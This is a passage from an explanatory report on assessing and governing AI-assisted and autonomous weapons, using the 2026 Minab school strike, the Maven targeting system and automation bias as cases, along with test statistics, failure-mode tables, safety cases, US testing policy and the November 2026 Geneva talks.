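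The images had appeared for less than a second, so participants had good reason to doubt their memory and to think a machine might have done better. A trained analyst with ten minutes to study a clear photograph would probably resist bad advice more often. But the participants were in a similar position to an operator who glimpses a target in a few seconds of video and then receives a confident classification.

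An assessor should ask how many wrong targets and how many correct targets a reviewer rejects, because overall accuracy can make a useful review look harmful. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 950 are correct, and a reviewer rejects 30 of the 50 wrong ones but also 57 of the correct ones. The review lowers the number of right decisions from 950 to 923, so judged by overall accuracy, the army would do better without it. But the 30 rejections prevent mistaken attacks, while staff can re-examine the 57 lost targets and perhaps attack them later.

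### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab. The missiles flew to a target that people had approved with the help of Maven, a decision-support system, so this was not an autonomous weapon attack. Vals later used the strike to test language models.

Reports of the death toll differ. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Other reports put the total at 168 or more, including adults.

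The school building was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A wall was built between the school and the compound at some point between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. Images from 2018 show painted walls, a football pitch and rows where pupils lined up, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The school also had its own website.

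In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The note had no effect because the tool was not connected to the official target database, a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several more times without updating the database. Before the war, the old classification went into Maven along with those of other possible targets, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, a German account of Bloomberg's reporting.

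The Decoder also cites a report that the images were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, after the wall and the play area had appeared. Newer images would have helped, but someone looking for signs of a school might have found them in the old ones.

### Who failed to notice

Unnamed sources have given several accounts of what caused the school strike. In a March article for the news site Semafor, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the human analysts who compile target lists. Reviewers would normally check a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they saw anything odd, they could ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make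 this mistake because even an internet search could have turned up the school.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites CNN's sources, who said in July that senior officers had set aside alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform so they could move quickly. The alerts warned that old information needed checking again. Staff had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites unverified.

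In September, people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

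These accounts are mostly compatible. Analysts may have left the record out of date, and staff may have assumed that Maven would flag the error, while Maven worked as Palantir had designed it to. The staff would then have made the same mistake as the students did when their aid gave no alert. Semafor's sources explain how the error entered the database, and Bloomberg's explain why later checks did not remove it.

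CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If an alert appeared on the Minab record, the officers who dismissed it chose speed despite a warning, which is not automation bias. The alerts may have appeared in a different program from the one staff relied on, or on so many records that nobody considered each one. The Pentagon has not published the systems' logs, which should show whether this record carried an alert, who saw it and who dismissed it. Officials told The Straits Times' sources that they meant to withhold the inquiry's report until after the November 2026 US elections at the earliest.

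Old records and haste can also lead to such strikes without AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the Minab strike with a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 US strike that killed ten civilians after a mistaken identification. On present evidence, Maven contributed to the Minab strike by letting staff process far more targets in the time they had, and perhaps by making them feel that something was checking the data.

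### One target every 86 seconds

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't show how long people had to review each target, because most of the review took place before the attacks began and many people worked at the same time. Several people also handled each target. According to Berliner Zeitung, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, planners, lawyers and commanders all handled the Minab site.

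The average time for one check depends on different numbers:

time per check = (reviewers × hours each worked) / (targets × checks per target)

Suppose 30 people worked 12 hours a day for three days, and three of them separately checked each of 1,000 targets. Each check could last about 22 minutes. With 300 people, it could last more than three and a half hours, and with six people working one 12-hour day, it could last only 86 seconds. The military has not published the numbers needed to tell which estimate is closest. By contrast, the 20 seconds reported for Lavender came from a source describing how long officers spent on each person.

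Even the true average could mislead. If staff spent an hour on each mobile missile launcher but just copied the old entry for a fixed site, the average would seem adequate although nobody had examined the school.

The evidence that time was short is better. Berliner Zeitung reports that staff had only days to do work that had previously taken weeks or months, and that they reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets in that time. The pace may have mattered more later in the war, because staff could not have checked a target months before if they selected it during the fighting. The Arms Control Association cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

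Besides lacking time, the reviewers either did not have in front of them or did not look for the independent information in the analyst's note, the school's website and Iranian business listings. Some of them believed that Maven performed a check that its maker says was never Maven's responsibility, and Bloomberg could not establish where this belief came from. Officers had the authority to delay the strike, but those who wanted to use it had less support than before. CNN's sources said that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one.

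### Displays and training

Better displays are the cheapest remedy where the right information already exists. On the Vincennes, an arrow beside the altitude to show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending would have cost little. Similarly, a list of fixed targets could show, next to each target's name, the date someone last confirmed what the building is. The date of the latest review would not be enough, because reviewers looked at the Minab site repeatedly without correcting its entry.

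A display can't help supervisors catch errors if they ignore it. In August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Ding notes that the ship's navigation system had alerts, but the crew ignored them because the display was crowded and hard to interpret. Crews also routinely switched off its touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident. The Navy had modernized the system without consulting its own experts on how people use equipment.

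Warnings lose their value when they are too common. If 600 of 1,000 target records carry a warning about their age, an officer under pressure to start a campaign learns little about any one target from it. An assessor should ask how many warnings appear in a normal day, what share of them reveal a real problem, and how often staff dismiss one without writing down a reason.

Training should teach operators how their particular system fails. The Patriot crews needed to know that their system could mistake a jet for an anti-radiation missile and that nearby radars could create false tracks, and the staff at Central Command needed to know what Maven did not check. General lessons about AI are a weaker substitute, and Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a little general knowledge may even make people too trusting.

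Even good training covers only known failures. Crews also forget it over time, and a software update can make it inaccurate. If a new version no longer confuses jets with missiles but begins to confuse drones with missiles, crews who learned the old fault will watch for the wrong error. Makers should therefore send every unit a list of known errors with each update, and commanders should set aside time for crews to practise spotting them.

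### Second checks and software that objects

A compulsory second check, like a second sensor, helps much only if its errors are independent of those of the first. If two reviewers each overlook 40 per cent of wrong targets, together they miss 16 per cent when their mistakes are unrelated, but close to 40 per cent when both read the same outdated record. The site in Minab passed through more stages than most armed forces would have the resources for, but none of them corrected the original wrong classification.

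The second reviewer should therefore start from different evidence, such as a recent image with the target's category removed, and write down what the building appears to be before seeing the official answer. This avoids what happened in Holbrook's experiment, where people changed a correct judgement after hearing the machine's. A blind check takes longer than confirming an existing entry. If each one takes 15 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 250 hours, which costs little compared with 1,000 missiles.

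US doctrine includes target vetting, a check of the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is optional and that it is not publicly known whether staff carried it out before the strike. Software could enforce vetting by blocking strikes on any target whose identity no one has confirmed within a set period. Commanders will want a way to override this block in an emergency. The override should require a named officer to give a reason for each target, so that a single order cannot clear a thousand warnings.

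Delay is also dangerous in air defence, because a Patriot crew that waits for a second opinion may let a real missile through. Designers can allow automatic fire only at objects whose speed and path no aircraft could match, and require a human command for everything else. This rule would still have allowed automatic fire at the false ballistic track that led to the loss of the F/A-18, so the crew would also need another radar or a direct link to the aircraft controllers.

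The newest remedy is software that looks for reasons to reject a target. A source told Bloomberg that after the strike, Palantir built tools that recheck the underlying intelligence for disqualifying facts and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. By November 2026 the company was promoting its focus on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Palantir has not published results showing how many bad targets the tools catch.

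Such a tool, like a language model that checks target files, could have caught the error in Minab only if it had access to the 2019 note or another source that showed the school. It could also lead staff to check less, because those who once assumed that Maven would flag stale data would now have a better reason to assume this. The tool should therefore list the sources it searched and their dates, and display "not checked" differently from "checked, no objection found".

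None of these remedies works unless someone acts on objections. The analyst in 2019 did object, in the only way the tool allowed. In a letter of 24 July, US senator Kaine (2026) asked the defence secretary what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and what happens to the target afterwards. A workable rule would suspend a target as soon as anyone records a specific doubt and keep it suspended until a named person resolves the doubt. For a weapon already in flight, the equivalent is a stop command that any supervisor can give without asking permission, and a munition that breaks off safely when it receives the command.

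An assessor can test whether supervision works by planting errors. In an exercise, staff process several hundred realistic targets, and the assessor hides known mistakes among them, such as a school with an outdated military label. The planted errors should be rare and staff should not know when they will appear, because people search harder when they expect to find something. The exercise should run at wartime speed, with the usual number of staff and the commander pressing for results. If supervisors catch 12 of 40 planted errors, the maker cannot claim that human review removes most mistakes.

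## Testing the whole weapon and deciding whether and where it may be used

An assessor who has checked the target profile, classifier, guidance and supervision still has to find out how often the complete weapon fails. If a munition completes 50 test flights without attacking anything it should not, it may still make a wrong attack on one flight in 20, because a munition with that failure rate would have about an 8 per cent chance of achieving the same record.

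### How much a clean record proves

If a weapon fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessor chooses a failure rate to rule out and a level of confidence, *C*. There must then be enough trials that a weapon with that failure rate would pass them all with a probability of no more than 1 − *C*. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C* for *n* gives:

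*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a failure rate of 1 per cent and a confidence of 95 per cent, *n* is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so testers need 299 trials without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

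A confidence of 95 per cent means that a weapon with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would pass the test no more than 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the weapon is good enough. A good weapon can also fail the test, since a munition with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Testers can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but they then need 473 trials to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent or more with the same confidence.

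The result also depends on what counts as a trial. If a munition correctly ignores 2,995 civilian vehicles, the test rules out a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent per vehicle. But a munition with a rate just below that would still have about a 63 per cent chance of marking at least one civilian vehicle as a target on a flight that passes 1,000 of them. A maker's quoted rate per vehicle is therefore a poor guide to the risk per flight.

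Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. They count an AI system as successful when it detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person. By the same logic, a munition that breaks off an attack because the target is unclear has not failed. The maker should still report how often this happens, because a munition that always breaks off would never make a wrong attack.

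### Why 299 trials are a minimum

The formula assumes that trials are independent, which they seldom are. Suppose testers fly the weapon 30 times a day for ten days, and its failures depend entirely on the day's weather. All the flights on a given day would succeed or fail together, so the 300 flights would amount to only ten trials. Ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26 per cent. The results of real flights are usually less closely related, but testers still learn more from new days, places and vehicles than from repeating the same run.

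Trials must also resemble the conditions in which the weapon will be used. If only 9 of the 299 flights took place in snow, those 9 rule out only failure rates above 28 per cent in snow. An army that wants to rule out failure rates above 1 per cent in each of five kinds of weather needs 299 trials in each, or 1,495 in all.

Any change to the weapon, including a repair made during the test, restarts the count. If a munition fails on flight 200 and engineers correct the fault, the corrected version needs 299 new flights without a failure, not just the 99 that remained. Without this rule, a maker could keep changing the weapon until one version passed by luck. A version with a failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, but if a maker submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. The assessor therefore needs the results of every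 series of tests, including abandoned ones.

Munitions that share software can fail together, and an average failure rate does not show how many could fail on the worst day. A rate of 0.1 per cent could mean that about one munition in a thousand fails each day, or that all thousand fail on one day in a thousand. Having one munition confirm another's target may not help much, because AI agents that used the same model tended to fail together in experiments that Pan and colleagues cite.

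Few armed forces could afford to fire thousands of live shots of one munition, so assessors combine several methods that each provide a different kind of evidence.

### A table of failure modes

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is an old engineering method that Pan and colleagues adapt to AI. A team writes down how each step of the system could fail, what would cause the failure, how anyone would notice it, and what would prevent or limit it. The table below applies the method to an imaginary munition that recognizes armoured vehicles.

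| Failure | Cause | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks a lorry on mud as an armoured vehicle | Training images showed most armoured vehicles on mud | Answers change when testers swap backgrounds | Photograph every type on every kind of ground and retrain |
| Marks a combine harvester as an armoured vehicle | Training images included no farm machinery | High scores on test images of unlisted vehicles | Add the missing category and avoid farmland |
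| Attacks an armoured ambulance | It shares a chassis with a troop carrier | A test ambulance scores above the threshold | Remove vehicles with that chassis from the target profile |
| Attacks after one mistaken video frame | The attack rule uses single frames | Recorded categories change from frame to frame | Require agreement over many frames |
| Attacks outside the permitted area | Jamming corrupts the satellite position | Satellite position and landmarks disagree | Block attacks when the position is uncertain |
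| Many munitions make a new error together | An update changed the classifier's weights | Errors appear when testers repeat old tests | Release updates in stages and keep the power to ground a version |

Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which a system senses and acts, actions that exceed the system's authority, and the surrounding network of systems and organizations. These levels can help the team find rows missing from the table. A team of only machine-learning engineers, for example, might fill the table with classifier errors and leave out the attack beyond the permitted area.

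Teams often rank the rows by multiplying scores from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, but this can rank a minor failure above a lethal one. An attack on an ambulance might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, while a munition wasted on a decoy scores 3 × 7 × 4 = 84. The assessor should require a control for every failure that could kill a bystander, whatever its combined score.

The table lists only failures that somebody thought of and shows whether the maker has a control for each. Because each row describes one failure, the table can miss combinations like the tow rope and the distance rule in the Navy's drone-boat accident. Accident reports can suggest new rows, but Pan and colleagues warn against calculating failure rates from them, since the reports rarely record how often the system worked without trouble.

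### Simulation

Engineers can simulate a munition in a million engagements in fog, smoke and traffic without endangering anyone. They can also concentrate on rare, difficult cases and inject faults, such as a frozen camera or a false position. If a certain mixture of smoke and buses occurs on 1 flight in 1,000 and the munition fails in 20 per cent of simulations of it, that mixture adds about 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Field testers might wait years to encounter the mixture often enough to measure its effect.

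A million simulated flights without a failure would rule out a failure rate of 0.0003 per cent, but only for the conditions that the programmers thought to include. Simulation is therefore more useful for finding faults than for showing that none remain.

Testers can measure the gap between simulation and field trials by running the same engagements in both, and they should compare individual results as well as averages. Suppose a munition fails in 8 of 200 field trials and in 8 of the matching simulations. The averages agree, but if only two engagements ended in failure in both, the simulator missed six real failures and predicted six that did not happen, so it would be a poor guide to where the weapon is safe.

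### Field trials and red teams

Field trials use the real sensor and airframe in real weather, so they can reveal faults that nobody modelled. To save munitions, testers can carry the seeker on an aircraft and record what it would have attacked. These flights test recognition but not the final dive, the fuse or the warhead, so testers still need to fire some complete weapons.

A test range also lacks much of what makes war difficult. The vehicles belong to the testers, no families are fleeing along the road, and nobody is really surrendering. Testers can bring in buses, tractors and ambulances in realistic proportions, and can use actors or dummies when the warhead is inert, but they cannot reproduce everything that frightened people do.

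The trial should also cover the crew, the displays and the pace of work. Opinio Juris argues that testing a model in a controlled, static setting reveals little about how people use it under pressure in a military hierarchy. As an example of a trial that measured the wrong thing, it cites the Pentagon's report that software for protecting civilians cut the time needed to validate information about their surroundings by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the figure, and even if it is right, it does not show that the information was more accurate.

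Unlike ordinary trials, red teams test a weapon against an opponent who adapts. One successful deception proves that a weakness exists. However, the sample-size formula does not apply to a red team's results, because an enemy does not choose tactics at random, so ten failed attempts cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. The assessor should use the results to change the weapon or narrow its permitted use, then let the red team attack the changed version.

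### A written safety case

A safety case connects all this evidence to a specific claim. For the imaginary munition, the claim might be that on these 12 kilometres of road, after civilians have left, fewer than 1 flight in 100 will attack anything except an armoured vehicle. Each part of the claim needs support. Background-swapping tests support the claim that the classifier recognizes vehicles, 299 flights without a failure support the claimed failure rate, and recent surveillance supports the assumption that civilians have left.

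Writing out the argument makes gaps easier to see. For example, if all 299 flights took place in summer, there is no evidence that the claim holds in January. Writing it out also shows how doubts accumulate. If the claim depends on five conditions, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 77 per cent.

A safety case cannot make weak evidence stronger, and a manufacturer that writes its own has a reason to look for support and overlook problems. An independent reviewer should therefore try to disprove it. Pan and colleagues also want the safety case to list the events that require new evidence. For a weapon, these include any software update, the appearance of a new type of enemy vehicle, and the return of civilians to the area.

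### How the United States tests autonomous weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. It does not set a number of tests or an acceptable failure rate. Most public information about testing comes from the United States, which has not ratified the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

The 2023 version of the main US rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires realistic tests against an adapting enemy and new tests after software changes. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard the United States has deliberately left open because the right level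 depends on the circumstances. Like Article 36, the directive sets no maximum failure rate.

The directive may soon change. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security requires systems to be reliable, robust and controllable. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. The update was still pending on 24 July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

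Separate guidance on targeting has already changed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision that says US forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future warfare. The revision calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, which is compatible with the revision if the official was describing current practice and the revision describes a possible future.

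Rules for testing need people to enforce them, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut staff and drop work that the law did not require. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has overseen tests of major US weapons for more than four decades. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office's civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Hegseth estimated that the reorganization would save $300 million a year.

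The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025 and removed 90 of them after the order. Some of the 90 had been cancelled or merged, and the armed services also run their own tests, so the removals do not mean that 90 weapons went untested. If no programmes were added to the list, the number per civilian employee still rose from about 1.6 to 2.8. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes being fast-tracked into service.

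The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US audit office, examined the effects of the cuts in its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Staff told the auditors that they had taken on too many programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. The audit does not identify a weapon that failed because of the cuts. The cuts matter for autonomous weapons because an independent tester has less reason than a maker to stop after a lucky series of trials.

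GAO found similar shortages in a second office. Its *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviews the Pentagon's programme for responsible AI. The department had 378 reported uses of AI at the time. Only three of the ten posts in the division that promotes the programme were filled in February, and 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to help parts of the department solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

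GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered use. Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. But if no one monitors a system in use, the department cannot tell whether its test results still hold.

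Commanders also have reason to want faster approval, because troops under drone attack may die while officials study a defence. A memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September tells officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it forbids the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. This saves time without reducing safety if officials treat every retrained classifier as a material change. If they treat retraining as routine maintenance, they will be relying on old test results for software that nobody has tested. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy of recent counter-drone guidance,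 apparently this memorandum.

### Setting limits on use

The assessor should specify where a weapon may be used, rather than simply approve or reject it. A weapon with a known error rate can be acceptable in one place and reckless in another, because the number of wrong attacks depends on how many civilians it encounters.

Suppose a munition wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as a target and attacks the first vehicle it marks. The table gives the chance that it marks at least one civilian vehicle, assuming its errors are independent and no military vehicle appears first.

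| Road and time | Civilian vehicles met | Chance of a wrong mark |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated track, 30 minutes | 1 | 0.1% |
| Main road, 30 minutes | 100 | 10% |
| Main road, 6 hours | 1,200 | 70% |

The software is identical in all three cases. Limiting the area and the duration lowers the risk by a factor of 700, more than any likely improvement to the classifier would.

The area and duration of an attack also have to match the judgement that justified it. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent against a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. At 30 kilometres per hour, each could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its old position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. The commander approved an attack on one formation, but drones searching this whole area would be looking for any tank, among villages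 that nobody had assessed. Limiting the search to two kilometres around the original position would keep the attack close to what the commander considered.

Limits on targets should name objects the weapon can distinguish reliably and that are military by nature. The rule on civilian presence should specify a date as well as a place, because people return to their homes. If the approval assumes that an area is empty of civilians, somebody has to confirm this shortly before launch.

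Software can enforce these limits only if it has the right position and time, so it should block the attack when either is in doubt. An assessor should also ask for a physical limit. For example, a munition that flies at 100 kilometres per hour and carries fuel for 30 minutes cannot travel more than 50 kilometres through still air, even if its software has the wrong position or time.

### When the link fails

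If the approval relies on a person who can stop the weapon, the weapon should lose its permission to choose new targets when it loses contact with that person. Otherwise an enemy could remove the supervision by jamming the radio. The weapon can monitor the link by checking for a short signal every second and breaking off only if several in a row are missing, so that a momentary gap does not end the mission.

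Finishing an attack on a target that a person has already selected is a different case. Just Security notes that early versions of the Switchblade 600, a US munition, could keep pursuing a selected target without a data connection. A person still chooses the target, but without the connection the operator can't call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the target.

No single action is safe for every weapon that breaks off an attack. A munition that flies home armed could pass over its own troops, and one that explodes in the air could hurt people below. The maker should specify a safe response for each stage of the flight and test it by cutting the link at that stage. Early in the flight, a munition might return to a cleared area. Later, it might disarm its warhead and crash in a field chosen before launch. If no stage has a safe response, the assessor should not approve a use that depends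 on the link.

### Records that let investigators find the cause

After a wrong attack, investigators need to find out whether the sensor, the classifier, the guidance, a command or the target profile was at fault. The weapon should therefore record its images, classifier scores, position and time, the state of its communications link and every command. The launcher should record the software version, the exact classifier weights, the target profile and the limits in force.

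A munition destroys much of its record on impact. It can transmit images and classifier scores during flight, but not through a jammed link, so it may also need a recorder built to survive the explosion. The launcher's record depends on neither a link nor such a recorder, so an assessor should require at least that record. Investigators who have the recorded images can rerun them through the classifier, changing one feature at a time to find what caused the error. They need the exact weights the munition used, because different weights would make it a different classifier.

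Armed forces should also keep records of uneventful missions, because investigators need them to calculate a failure rate. Pan and colleagues recommend a continuous process in which engineers report each failure, analyse it, correct it and check the correction. Someone outside the unit that launched the weapon should hold a copy of the records, since that unit may have reasons to get rid of them.

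### Ship-defence guns and weapons that hunt people

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), contrasts the narrow conditions of air defence with those of ground operations and cities, where developers now want to use software that is trained rather than programmed. An automatic gun on a warship shows why the narrow conditions matter.

The gun's target is a small object flying very fast towards the ship. Radar can measure its speed and path directly, and hardly any civilian object matches both. A missile that appears 6 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres per second arrives in 20 seconds, so the crew could be killed if the gun waited for a person to study it. The gun stays on the ship, the crew can switch it on only when they expect an attack, and they can stop it if something goes wrong. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised weapons of this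 kind from its senior review.

These guns still fire at the wrong targets. During the 1991 Gulf War, a US frigate's automatic gun fired at a cloud of decoy strips launched by the battleship Missouri, and some rounds hit the battleship, though nobody was hurt. The Patriot accidents show that air defence systems can kill friendly aircrews. The case for using a ship's automatic gun depends on keeping friendly and civilian aircraft out of its field of fire, so it is weaker near a busy coast.

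A weapon that targets people lacks most of these advantages. Suppose a town contains 10,000 civilians and 50 fighters, and a munition's software marks 90 per cent of the fighters and 0.1 per cent of the civilians as targets. It would mark 45 fighters and 10 civilians, so nearly one in five of the people it marked would be a civilian. To demonstrate even that false positive rate with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need 2,995 independent, representative civilians, all of whom the software correctly ignored. They would also have to include people carrying tools, running for shelter or standing beside a wounded fighter.

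The attacker also has less reason to hurry, since it can usually hold fire at less risk than a ship under missile attack can. It might be possible to justify such a weapon in an evacuated area where every remaining person is known to be a fighter. But an army can seldom establish that, and even then, fighters could be wounded or surrender after launch.

### Ban some weapons or rely on existing law?

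The Red Cross wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. It repeated this position in November 2026, according to Anews. A classifier's errors are difficult to predict and people are difficult to define as targets, which gives this position considerable support.

A ban on unpredictable weapons is hard to define, because every weapon sometimes fails. One workable version would prohibit any weapon whose maker cannot support a stated failure rate with evidence from the conditions in which it is meant to be used. A ban on targeting people is easier to define but hard to verify, because a software update could let a drone approved for attacking vehicles target people too. Inspectors would need access to software that states keep secret. States could still use the ban to judge an attack afterwards if records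 survived.

The United States and some other military powers have long argued that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. The laws of war already forbid attacking civilians, or attacking without distinguishing them from soldiers, with any weapon. These governments add that a new treaty could become outdated or prohibit technology that might reduce harm to civilians.

The duty to spare civilians still applies in full when a weapon is autonomous, but existing law does not specify what a state must test, how many failures it may accept or who outside its armed forces may inspect the results. A country that relies on national reviews therefore needs reviewers with enough staff and independence to do them, and the cuts in Washington weaken the case for relying on such reviews. A treaty without a common standard for evidence would have the same weakness.

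### Could machines make fewer mistakes than people?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that these weapons might eventually kill fewer civilians than people do. Machines do not become tired, frightened or vengeful, and an army can let them wait for a clearer view because losing a drone is less serious than losing a soldier. ARI also accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy, because AI can process large amounts of information quickly. Human error is common enough, as the Vincennes case shows, that it would be unreasonable to require machines to be perfect.

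To support the claim, testers would have to test people and machines on the same engagements with the same sensors. The people should be trained crews using the best available aids, and the time limit should reflect operational need instead of favouring the faster side. An independent group that knows the correct answers should count missed targets and wrong attacks separately.

Comparing the machine with human crews would take many trials. If crews make a wrong attack in 2 per cent of engagements and the machine in 1 per cent, testers would need about 2,300 engagements by crews and as many by the machine to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers because the cars had covered tens of millions of miles and human drivers' crashes were on record. No armed force has published a comparable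 record of engagements.

Machines with a lower error rate per attack than people could still cause more deaths if they make attacks easier to launch. For example, people who launch 100 attacks with a 2 per cent error rate make 2 wrong attacks, while machines that launch 1,000 with a 1 per cent error rate make 10. A comparison between them should therefore include the total harm each does in achieving the same military purpose.

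Opinio Juris calls the public evidence that AI systems reduce civilian casualties poor and contested. It cites a count by the monitoring group Airwars of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the 2026 war. The count shows that AI-assisted targeting did not make the war harmless to civilians, but it cannot show whether AI raised or lowered the toll, because nobody knows how many would have died without it. Opinio Juris wants states to prove before deployment that their systems can operate within the law, which is fair because the people at risk cannot test the systems themselves.

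### The two-year mandate from Geneva

States took up these disagreements at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them could block an agreement. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organizers to cancel some formal meetings, and the talks ran past 4 a.m. on the last day.

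On 21 November the members agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument". Some countries had rejected the word "negotiate" but accepted "elaborate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, said the work should determine which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which ones states could regulate. The expert group may also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, Anews reported.

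Thoeni called the agreement a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. The Red Cross regretted that it lacked a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had supported in a United Nations committee the month before. Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where a single government could not block a treaty. Such talks might produce stronger rules, but the countries that make many of the weapons could decline to join.
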